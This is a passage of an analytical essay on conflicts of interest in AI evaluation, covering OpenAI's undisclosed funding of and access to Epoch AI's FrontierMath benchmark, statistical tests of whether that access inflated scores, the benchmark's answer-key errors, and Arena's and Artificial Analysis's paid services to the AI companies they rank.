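Contributors needed to know about the sponsor before they agreed to take part. A mathematician who finds out a year later cannot take a problem back, because OpenAI has already seen it. Knowing about the sponsor would also have affected what fee to ask for. Epoch's failure to tell contributors was its most serious, and Epoch itself says the contract doesn't excuse it. But the disclosure that the contract clearly allowed would have been weak. A contributor who heard only that "an AI company" was paying could still have assumed that the company would never see the questions, especially after signing an agreement to keep them secret.

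Epoch apparently did not write to the contributors even after OpenAI agreed to let Epoch name it. Both meemi and bruce reported no such message after 20 December, and Epoch did not say that it was contacting contributors individually until the clarification of 23 January.

Leaving out OpenAI's name in November 2024 did little to distort the first scores, because OpenAI's models did as badly as the rest, but it did affect what people believed about the test. meemi quoted an Ars Technica article from that month which explained that the questions remained unpublished "so that AI companies can't train against it". Epoch's announcement did not mention that one AI company was entitled to most of the answers, so the journalist could not have learned this from it. Because OpenAI had forbidden any mention of itself, readers could not tell that the benchmark had a corporate sponsor.

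One LessWrong commenter suggested that people could get around this problem by routinely asking Epoch whether it had any undisclosed funders. Epoch could answer yes, no or "can't reply". The third answer would not break any contract, but readers would know to be careful.

In November, Epoch could also have held the paper back until OpenAI gave permission to disclose the sponsorship, an option it seems not to have discussed in public. Waiting would have delayed the paper by some weeks and perhaps lost Epoch some goodwill. But OpenAI presumably wanted a well-known benchmark, so a delay would have given it a reason to answer quickly. Once Epoch had published, OpenAI could choose when to allow disclosure, and it consented just before it had a record score to announce. Epoch's accounts do not explain why permission took so long, and the delay may have been ordinary corporate slowness. Whatever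 the reason, FrontierMath built its reputation as an independent test for six weeks, and OpenAI then used that reputation to promote o3.

The disclosure on 20 December was technically on time because it came a few hours before the announcement, but few people watching the livestream would have thought to check a mathematics paper's acknowledgements for changes made that morning. The word "support" was also vague. As a reader on LessWrong observed, it could mean many things besides money, and a tracker might use the same word for free access to models.

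The failure to disclose OpenAI's access to FrontierMath was a larger omission than the failure to disclose its funding. Knowing about the funding might have led readers to question why Epoch chose to test mathematics, or whether it would word its reports favorably. But they would have had reason to treat the 25.2% score as provisional only if they also knew that OpenAI held most of the solutions and had run the test itself. Ownership mattered less for that score but more for later comparisons, because OpenAI could decide whether competitors saw the same questions.

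Epoch has accepted that it "didn't clarify" access and ownership in December but gives no reason for the omission. Besiroglu said that the contract had barred any mention of OpenAI's access. The public accounts do not show whether that restriction lapsed when OpenAI gave its permission. If it did, Epoch was responsible for the roughly four weeks of silence about access before Besiroglu's reply. If it did not, OpenAI had agreed to let Epoch thank it but not to let Epoch explain what OpenAI had received.

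OpenAI's tie to FrontierMath is now much easier to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the results page for the hardest problems, states near the top that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The November 2024 announcement now ends with the thanks to OpenAI and a conflict of interest statement that covers ownership and access. Neither addition is dated, so a new reader could easily assume that Besiroglu and colleagues had named the sponsor from the beginning. The statement also refers to an "upcoming" version of the benchmark, with Xs in place of the month and day.

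Epoch AI still has not published what OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Its list of funders gives amounts for most of its large donations but none for contract work, which includes the original FrontierMath commission and two further FrontierMath jobs for OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of the data. The amount matters for judging how serious the conflict was. In April 2024 Epoch received about $4.1 million from Coefficient Giving for general support. If the commenter's rough estimate is even close, OpenAI's commission was worth between a tenth and a half of that.

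## Data access: what holding the questions can do to a score

OpenAI holds most of FrontierMath's problems and answers, and no other AI company does. Epoch's failure to disclose this does not show that OpenAI's scores were too high. Judging whether they were requires knowing how a company could use the material and whether the published scores show signs of such use.

### How a company could gain

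The crudest way to raise a score using the questions is to train a model on the problems and their solutions, so that it recalls answers instead of working them out. This can happen by accident if the files end up in the text a company collects for training.

A company could also train a new model on problems similar to FrontierMath's. It might pay mathematicians to write new ones on the same topics, or have another model generate thousands of variants. The new model would then have a lot of training in the mathematics that the test covers, without being trained on any actual FrontierMath problem. Some of that training would make it better at mathematics in general. The rest would help only with this kind of problem, which always has one exact answer that a program can check.

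A company that has the questions can raise its score without training on them. Companies usually have several versions of a model before a release, and they can run each one on FrontierMath and keep the top scorer. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each would average 25% on 300 problems. A single run has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so the best of the ten would typically score up to 4 points too high by luck.

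Finally, staff can study the problems a model gets wrong and adjust its prompts and tools, for example if it stops too early or needs a particular algebra program.

The verbal agreement that Besiroglu described covered only the use of the material in training. Read literally, it rules out training on the problems. It probably also rules out training on variants generated from them, but not training on new problems written by someone who has read the originals. It leaves the company free to choose model versions by their scores or to tune the scaffold. McAleese's later assurance would rule out all four uses, but it covered only o1 and o3.

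Epoch can look for memorised answers by checking whether a model scores higher on the problems OpenAI has than on the ones Epoch withholds. But practice on similar problems, or a better scaffold, would raise both scores, so this comparison could miss their effect.

| Use of the material | Does a promise not to train rule it out? | Would it open a gap between shared and held-out problems? |
|---|---|---|
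| Training on the problems and answers | Yes | Yes |
| Training on similar problems | Only if the promise covers derived material | Probably a small one |
| Choosing the version with the best score | No | Yes, but usually a small one |
| Tuning prompts and tools | No | Probably a small one |

The held-out problems are also less secret in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, the main set, than in Tier 4. Tiers 1–3 had 290 private problems before Epoch revised the benchmark in June 2026. OpenAI had the wording of all of them and the solutions to 237, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, so it could have hired people to solve the other 53. In Tier 4, OpenAI had the wording and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch withheld both for the other 20.

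The wording of those 20 questions was still partly within OpenAI's reach, because Epoch had to send them to OpenAI's models. To test GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch entered them by hand on the ChatGPT website. Epoch keeps the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, Epoch used another hosting firm "for data security".

### OpenAI's scores and Epoch's

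OpenAI's announced scores for its first two models with FrontierMath results after the benchmark's launch were much higher than Epoch's.

| Model | OpenAI's figures | Epoch's own run |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 25.2% (December 2024) | About 10% (April 2025, released version) |
| o3-mini | 20% with eight tries per problem; 32% with Python | 11% |

The o3-mini figures appear in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said during the livestream that o3 scored "over 25%" with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used an unusually large amount of computing power on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* called the figure a likely upper bound, from a version that used more computing power than the one OpenAI released.

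Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's tests. It suggests three innocent explanations for the difference between their scores: OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing power, or a different set of problems. OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap in o3's scores. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If all 180 were among Epoch's 290, and o3 had failed the other 110, it would still have scored nearly 16%. Differences in computing and model version are the obvious candidates for the rest of the gap. For o3-mini, Python alone isn't a sufficient explanation, because Epoch's standard setup also lets models run Python code.

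Later experiments show how much test conditions can affect a score. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29% with ten times the usual token limit, though some of that gain may be chance. OpenAI provided free credits for the run. Extra tries made a much bigger difference. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web, solved 27% of the problems on a single try and 49% at least once in 16 tries. OpenAI ran those tests and Epoch graded them.

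ChatGPT Agent also solved 14 problems that no other model had solved in Epoch's records. Epoch attributed this to web search, which none of the other models had. That is plausible, since some problems depend on obscure results in the literature. But the article does not break the 14 down into shared and held-out problems, which would have been a useful check.

The gap in o3's scores is fairly weak evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. OpenAI could see most of Epoch's 290 problems, so a model that had memorised the answers should have done well in Epoch's run too. A gap between a company's own test and an outside one fits better with a specially tuned scaffold, a favourable choice of version or extra computing. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart only if OpenAI published its settings and the model's answers.

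### Shared and held-out problems

Directly comparing a model's results on shared and held-out problems avoids these difficulties, because the same tester runs the same model on both. But the comparison relies on a small number of problems.

If a benchmark has 250 shared problems and 50 held-out ones, and a model can solve about 25% of either group, the standard error of each score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n), where n is the number of problems in the group. This is 2.7 points for the shared group and 6.1 for the held-out group. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 6.7 points. At the usual 95% level, the gap between the scores has to be almost twice that, about 13 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

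If access added 10 points on the shared problems, this comparison would detect it only about a third of the time. Withholding half of the 300 problems would lower the detection threshold only to about 10 points. A benchmark of this size can reveal wholesale memorisation, but a modest advantage would probably go undetected.

Epoch has published such comparisons for several OpenAI models.

| Model and problem set | Solved, shared with OpenAI | Solved, held out |
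|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The GPT-5 Pro row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out problems. One would expect a difference in this direction if access helped, but Epoch AI notes that it is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points in favour of the shared ones, so the result is compatible with either no advantage or a large one.

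On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", which is fair. GPT-5.4 Pro failed 21 of the 28 shared problems, although OpenAI had all their solutions. A model trained heavily on those solutions should have done far better.

The gap is so wide, though, that the two groups of problems may not be equally hard. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 0.07 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Access to problems can't plausibly make a model worse at them, so the most likely explanations are chance and an easier held-out group. An easier held-out group could hide a real advantage on the shared problems. Epoch could check this by splitting the scores of Google's and Anthropic's models the same way.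 If those models also scored about 30 points higher on the held-out problems, the gap would come from the problems themselves. Epoch's posts on these records give the split only for OpenAI's models.

### How companies without access scored

Models from companies without access have often matched or beaten OpenAI's. In September 2025, Epoch ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 first, at 24.83%, and OpenAI's o4-mini second, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 came next, both ahead of OpenAI's o3. A month later, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 29% when Epoch ran it by hand, matching the best single run Epoch had seen from any model.

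Tier 4 was similarly close, with GPT-5 Pro beating Deep Think by one problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro then held the record at 19%, ahead of GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting on 17%, until GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31%. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the revised benchmark with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who wrote problems for Tier 4, reports that OpenAI's newest models were slightly above 90% by November, with Anthropic's close behind.

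These results show that a company can score very well without access, but OpenAI's models might still have scored lower without it. Nobody can test this directly, because it would require a version of GPT-5 from an OpenAI that never received the problems.

Technical failures also make the comparison less exact. If Google's servers still returned an error after at least ten retries, Epoch AI marked the problem as wrong. Epoch marked three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 Tier 4 problems wrong for this reason, so its 19% score could have been as much as 6 points higher. In July 2025, Grok 4 had technical errors on eight of the 48 problems and scored 2%. xAI had paid for that evaluation and provided computing credits, and Epoch says it kept full editorial independence.

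When GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out, Epoch switched to the ChatGPT website and tested the model by hand. Epoch had also tested Google's and xAI's most expensive models by hand in 2025, so this need not be favouritism. But how a tester handles failed requests can easily move a Tier 4 score by several points, about as much as a modest advantage from data access would.

### Version 2: when the answers were wrong

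The largest known distortion in FrontierMath came from errors in its problems, not from who could see them. In May 2026 Epoch AI posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released version 2 on 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4, which left 338.

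Epoch had expected far fewer errors. It originally estimated the error rate at 7%, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems in Tiers 1–3.

The errors probably misled Epoch's own researchers. In the October article, Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once by any model. It estimated that even with endless retries, the models available then would not get past 70%. Allowing generously for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that the models likely couldn't solve about 20%. But the audit found errors in 43% of Tiers 1–3, which left 57% without known errors. The two 57% figures match partly by coincidence, since a model can sometimes get credit on a faulty problem. Still, errors in the benchmark probably explain much of what looked like a limit on the models' abilities.

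Scores on version 2 were higher "across the board", but the rankings stayed similar, according to the 12 June issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied that is based partly on a secondary leaderboard, gives before-and-after scores for Tier 4. GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting rose from about 35% to 72.5%. Google's AI co-mathematician, a system for mathematical research, rose from 48% to about 76%, although its earlier run, unlike other models' runs, had no cap on computing.

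The rise for GPT-5.5 is about as large as the corrections could produce. Its old score corresponds to 17 correct answers out of 48. If it had first failed all seven problems that Epoch removed and all 12 that were corrected, and then solved the corrected ones, it would have reached 29 out of 41, or 71%. That would take a lot of luck, so some of the increase may come from differences between the two runs.

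Errors therefore changed scores more than any detected effect of access. The 37-point rise on Tier 4 exceeds even the 25-point upper limit for GPT-5.4 Pro's advantage on Tiers 1–3, though the two figures concern different problems and models. Access could still matter more to which company is ahead, because it can help only OpenAI, while a wrong answer key hurts every good model. A 5-point advantage would have been enough to change the order at the top of Tier 4 several times.

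Correcting errors in a benchmark can also favor one company. In January 2026 Epoch fixed two faulty Tier 4 problems it had noticed while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. It regraded old answers to one and reran the leading models on the other. Only OpenAI's models gained from the corrections. GPT-5.2 Pro gained two correct answers, which account for 4 points of its 31% score. The corrections appear to have been right, but a tester who examines one company's wrong answers more closely than another's will tend to find the faulty problems that lowered that company's score.

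Faulty answers can also help to detect memorisation. A model that had memorised the answer key would repeat its mistakes, and version 1 would have marked those answers as correct. For example, the wording of one of FrontierMath's public sample problems contained an error, and Epoch AI found that several models had been giving the right answer to the question as printed. The published answer was different and anyone could have trained on it, so those models were evidently working the problem out. Epoch could check the private problems, at least where it corrected the answer and not the question, by counting how often each company's models had given the faulty answer. An unusually high count for OpenAI's models on shared problems would be much stronger evidence of training on the answers than a 10-point gap in scores.

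OpenAI had some part in the audit, but its role is unclear. Epoch AI lists the audit among its work with the company but doesn't describe it, and the release notes for version 2 don't mention OpenAI's role. OpenAI may have paid for the review, supplied the AI model that flagged errors, or checked problems itself. Some involvement was hard to avoid because OpenAI owns the original problems and has a say over who may see them.

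Other AI companies would have reason to care whether OpenAI's staff saw the held-out solutions during the audit, because those problems could then no longer serve as a holdout set. The choice of reviewing model also matters, because an AI reviewer is most likely to notice a wrong answer on a problem it can solve itself. An audit that relied on one company's model might therefore repair more of the problems that suit that company. The results show no sign of favouritism, since Anthropic's model ranked first and the rankings barely changed.

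The best FrontierMath scores are now around 90%, which leaves little room for an advantage of any kind to show. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids the problem of secret answers by using 68 questions that no mathematician had answered as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five AI systems tested, solved two problems (3%). No company can start with the answers, but the questions are public, so any company can still practise on similar ones, choose among versions of its model by their scores, or tune its tools.

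## Leaderboards that sell services to the companies they rank

AI companies that pay Arena or Artificial Analysis are usually buying private tests of their own models. Both firms say these payments don't affect their public rankings, but they have a conflict of interest because their customers also want to rank well. When a company sponsors a particular piece of work, as OpenAI did when it paid Epoch AI to make FrontierMath, readers who know about the payment can be careful with that work. A customer may come back every few months, which gives the tracker a reason to keep it happy in everything it publishes.

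### Arena's business

Arena began at Berkeley in 2023 and became a company in April 2025. The next month it raised $100 million in a seed round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, the University of California's investment office. The company, then called LMArena, promised users that it would never sacrifice their trust for commercial success.

Arena launched its first product, AI Evaluations, that September. According to LMArena's *New Product*, customers get detailed results from Arena's voters, samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery dates. They can use the samples to verify the results (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but also to learn what voters like. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said that it competes "for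 the same dollar" as the firms that hire people to help refine AI models. An AI company can therefore buy Arena's help in building a model that Arena's voters will prefer.

Annualised revenue grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web. These figures project recent sales over a full year, and customers pay by use, so the income could fall quickly. Sacra, which researches private companies, infers from the speed of growth that a few large customers provided most of the early revenue.

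Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports a further round in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, which brings the total raised to $450 million. Arena now needs more revenue to justify that valuation, and AI companies' testing budgets are its most obvious source of growth. The strict limit on private testing that its critics have asked for would probably reduce its sales.

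### The Leaderboard Illusion

The most detailed criticism of Arena appeared in April 2025, before Arena had a product to sell. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large AI companies. It used data from about 2 million battles (Arena's term for head-to-head comparisons), covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena had published most of these records. The researchers added 5,800 battles scraped from the site in early 2025, recording the anonymous models' replies about their own identity.

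The researchers found that AI companies could test several unreleased versions of a model at once, see the scores and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested 10 in the first three months of the year. The researchers found no private tests by academic groups. Their counts rely on models' statements about who made them, which can be wrong, but Arena did not dispute the count of 27 in its reply. Private testing was routine by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 public models.

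One of Meta's variants reached second place on the leaderboard, but Meta released a different model to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "customized" to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the public version to the site.

Testing on Arena also gives a company data, because visitors' prompts go to the servers that run its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. The shares differed partly because Arena showed some models more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while a model from Reka, a start-up, appeared in at most 3.3%. Companies also received data through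 private variants. When Cohere, an AI company that took part in the research, went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

To estimate how much such data helps a model, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They then tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

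| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "up to 112%" gain in the paper's abstract. The gain is less impressive than it sounds, since the best copy only matched an older small model. Still, the model improved on Arena-style prompts without improving on MMLU, as one would expect if it were learning to do well on one particular test. Arena also reuses prompts, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

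The paper's last complaint was that Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 AI models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena had retired or sidelined 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones, a fairly small difference. Such removals can make the rankings less reliable. Arena calculates ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which can rank A above C without a direct contest if A usually beats B and B usually beats C. But this inference is unreliable if C left while visitors were asking mainly in English and A joined when they were asking more often in Russian. In a simulation with four AI models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

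Arena ranks Cohere's models, and eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, so the critics had a conflict of interest too. Cohere would benefit if Arena showed open-weight models more often and limited private tests by Cohere's larger rivals, as the paper recommended. Cohere also promotes the study on its website. Another author worked at the Allen Institute for AI, whose models Arena also ranks.

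The paper prominently discloses Cohere's role and says the work began when Cohere noticed that Arena was showing its model less often than proprietary ones. A company without a model on the leaderboard might never have noticed. Because of the conflict of interest, findings that others can check, such as the counts from Arena's public records, deserve more trust than the judgement that Arena had "preferred" companies. Arena has confirmed the central practice, private testing, and the size of its effect can be calculated.

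### How choosing the best of 27 raises a score

Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants of a model, each with a true rating of 1,300. Voters' choices vary by chance, so each measured rating has a standard error of 5 points. Some variants will score around 1,295 and others around 1,305. On average, the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant will score about 1,310. If the company publishes only that score, the model's published rating will be about 10 points too high.

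The gain grows slowly with the number of variants tested. With the same standard error, the best of two variants would score about 3 points too high, the best of 10 about 8, and the best of 50 about 11. The gain is larger when there are fewer votes. If 3,000 votes give a standard error of 5 points, then 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum, give a standard error of nearly 9, and the best of 27 variants would score about 17 points too high.

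Ten points on Arena's scale is a very small difference in quality. A model rated ten points above another wins about 51.4% of the decisive votes between them. But the models' scores are so close together that ten points can change their order. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

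The researchers' simulation suggested a much larger effect, but the paper reports its size inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20, although more attempts should produce a larger gain. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so the gain reflects both luck and finding a better model.

### Arena's reply

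Arena answered the paper point by point. It said the 100-point figure came from an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores would spread. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note, makes the same argument. In Arena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the calculation above almost exactly. Arena's estimate is much more convincing than the paper's.

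Arena added that the error disappears as new people vote. This is true in the long run, but AI companies advertise their rank at launch. At the time, Arena published a new model's rating once it had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing, so a launch score could be based entirely on votes the company had already seen. If 3,000 old votes still count, adding 3,000 new ones only reduces a 10-point error to about 5 points.

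Arena also defended the testing itself. The Decoder quotes it as saying that if testing helps companies suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable if the company releases the variant that won and its competitors have had as many attempts. Meta did not release the Llama 4 variant it entered on the leaderboard.

Arena pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error. This does not answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two scores benefits from this kind of random variation.

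Arena denied giving anyone special treatment. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena's systems could handle, and that since January it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the suggestion that Arena reserved private testing for the biggest companies. Arena also denied that its policy was unstated, pointing to the rules it had published in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that all developers may test multiple variants, so the published rules had evidently not made this clear.

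Some of the remaining dispute was about definitions. Arena said that open models took part in 40.9% of battles, and objected that the paper counted only 8.8%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, whose developers publish more than the weights. The paper's figures for the two kinds of open model, 29.7% and 8.9%, add up to 38.6%, so the two sides roughly agree on the total. Arena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often, to please visitors.

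Finally, Arena objected that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge, rather than by Arena's own voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had noted that ArenaHard's rankings correlate almost perfectly with Arena's (98.6%). But that correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena's prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how far the same training would move a model on Arena's leaderboard.

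### What Arena changed

Arena adopted some of the paper's recommendations. The table compares them with its current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted: a company can withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena gives it the results privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time per company | No fixed limit: companies may test several, as far as Arena's systems allow |
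| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such quota |
| Show visitors the pairs whose order is least certain | Partly: public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted in June 2025 |

Arena's main safeguard against best-of-many selection is to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted since its release. It first proposed this only for companies that had tested more than 10 variants at once, and required 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every privately tested model, but doesn't specify the number of new votes or require Arena to discard the earlier ones. Arena can exclude earlier votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes since 1 July, according to its *Leaderboard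 Changelog*.

Arena now requires a company that wants a score before its model's public release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. This rule, which Arena added by April 2026, would have prohibited what Meta did with Llama 4.

Arena has partly backed away from sharing its data. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. By September, it had replaced that promise with a statement that it releases "a fraction" of its data. The current rules include the same statement, and Arena still gives companies conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models.

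*The Leaderboard Illusion* does not show what effect paying customers have on the rankings, because its data end in April 2025 and AI Evaluations began that September. Arena already had other reasons to favour large companies: they built more models, and their models attracted visitors. These companies have since become a source of income too, but no comparable audit seems to have examined the later period.

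Some of Arena's newer decisions involve more judgement than counting votes. Its leaderboard for AI agents scores behaviour, such as how well a model responds to correction. On 30 September 2026 Arena changed that measure because it gave the newest leading models no credit for needing fewer corrections. The change makes sense, since a model that gets things right the first time should score better, but it also favours the companies most likely to be large customers. Arena explained the change publicly, for "the community and our customers", and promised to release the recalculated scores. Outsiders would need both the old and new scores to check who gained.

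### Artificial Analysis

AI companies pay Artificial Analysis for private benchmarking, much as they pay Epoch AI for evaluations. Its other customers are businesses that subscribe to reports, such as a guide to choosing between renting chips and paying for a hosted model. The firm had just over 20 staff in January 2026. In a podcast interview that month, co-founder Micah Hill-Smith said that "no one pays to be on the website" (Latent Space, *Artificial Analysis*, 2026).

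Hill-Smith and his co-founder George Cameron run the public tests themselves because they don't trust companies' own figures. They cited Google, which had used 32 worked examples per topic to get Gemini 1.0 Ultra past GPT-4 on MMLU. But Artificial Analysis often relies on AI companies for access to new models, and a company could connect it to a better model than the public will get. To catch this, it opens accounts under unrelated web domains and repeats the tests without identifying itself. It tells the companies about this policy, and Hill-Smith said that none had objected, because each wants to know that its rivals can't cheat.

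These anonymous tests protect against one kind of cheating, but they work only after a model is on sale, and a company might still recognise a well-known benchmark from its questions. They also can't stop a company from training its models for the tests in the Intelligence Index, a problem Hill-Smith acknowledged. Artificial Analysis still chooses which tests to include in the index and how much weight to give each one. Repeated runs keep the margin of error to about one point, but a different choice of tests could change a model's score by more than that. An AI company that buys private benchmarking can't buy a higher score, but it may learn how the firm tests models and have more chances to argue for one benchmark over another.

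Artificial Analysis lists its investors on its website but not the size of their stakes. They include Nat Friedman, who also paid for the FrontierMath pilot, and Adam D'Angelo, who has served on OpenAI's board. Another is Shawn Wang, the podcast host who interviewed the founders. His investment is relevant to his introduction, which calls the firm the "independent gold standard" for AI benchmarking.

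### The comparison with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have had a similar conflict for half a century. A company that borrows money by selling bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay, and investors rely on the rating. Standard & Poor's charged investors instead until 1974, though by then its rival Moody's was already charging the companies.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to match them afterward. The increase appeared only for bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, where S&P could expect larger fees or the issuer's credit was weaker. A general improvement in the bonds can't easily explain the result, because Moody's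 had rated the same bonds throughout.

The comparison with AI leaderboards is imperfect, because a bond issuer pays for the rating itself, whereas an AI company gets its public rank free and pays for other work. Bond ratings also depend on an analyst's judgement, while Arena calculates its scores from strangers' votes using a published formula. Arena's staff would find it hard to favour one customer without altering data, but they have much more freedom to set the rules, including how many variants a company may test and which behaviour counts.

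Artificial Analysis uses both of Standard & Poor's payment models, charging the people who use its rankings and the companies it ranks. Its subscribers, like investors, need accurate rankings to choose what to buy, so the firm has a financial reason to resist pressure from AI companies. How strong that reason is depends on how much of its income comes from each group, which it has not published.

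Researchers could apply the same method to Arena. They would treat September 2025 as the date the payment model changed, and check whether customers' models then rose on Arena relative to their scores on a tracker whose funding had not changed. They would need a full list of customers, with the dates and amounts of their purchases. If every leading AI company were a customer, researchers would also have to compare large buyers with small ones, as Jiang and colleagues did with fees.

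The usual defence of both firms is that their business depends on their reputation. Sacra calls neutrality a structural part of Arena's business, because AI companies would stop paying for its evaluations if they thought rivals could buy a rank. This is a strong argument that the firms don't practise crude favouritism.

Concern for reputation is a weaker safeguard when a rule benefits all the large customers together. Generous private testing helps Google, OpenAI and Meta at the expense of smaller developers, who spend less, and of readers, who pay nothing. The companies with the most money to withdraw therefore have little reason to object. The complaint about Arena came from Cohere, a smaller competitor. Standard & Poor's also relied on its reputation in 1974, and its ratings still rose.

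Arena's recent history suggests that criticism does limited harm to a leaderboard's business. *The Leaderboard Illusion* led Arena to publish more of its rules and later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with an abstract that no longer named the companies. Arena's annualised revenue still reached $100 million within 14 months of the paper's release. Customers may have thought the problems minor or fixed, or they may have cared more about the leaderboard's influence than its accuracy. They also have few alternatives if they want a ranking by public vote, since Arena's only direct competitor, Yupp, closed in March 2026.

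## Dependence without payment: METR and access to AI companies' models

METR sells nothing to the AI companies whose models it tests, so unlike Arena it has no customers to lose, but the companies could still withdraw its access. OpenAI or Anthropic can let METR test a model before release, read the model's unedited reasoning and interview the staff who built it, and either company can refuse next time. Access dependence is a tracker's reliance on the companies it measures for models, data or cooperation that it can't get elsewhere. It creates a conflict of interest much as income does, because a tracker that wants to keep its access has a reason not to offend the companies that grant it.

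### What METR accepts and refuses

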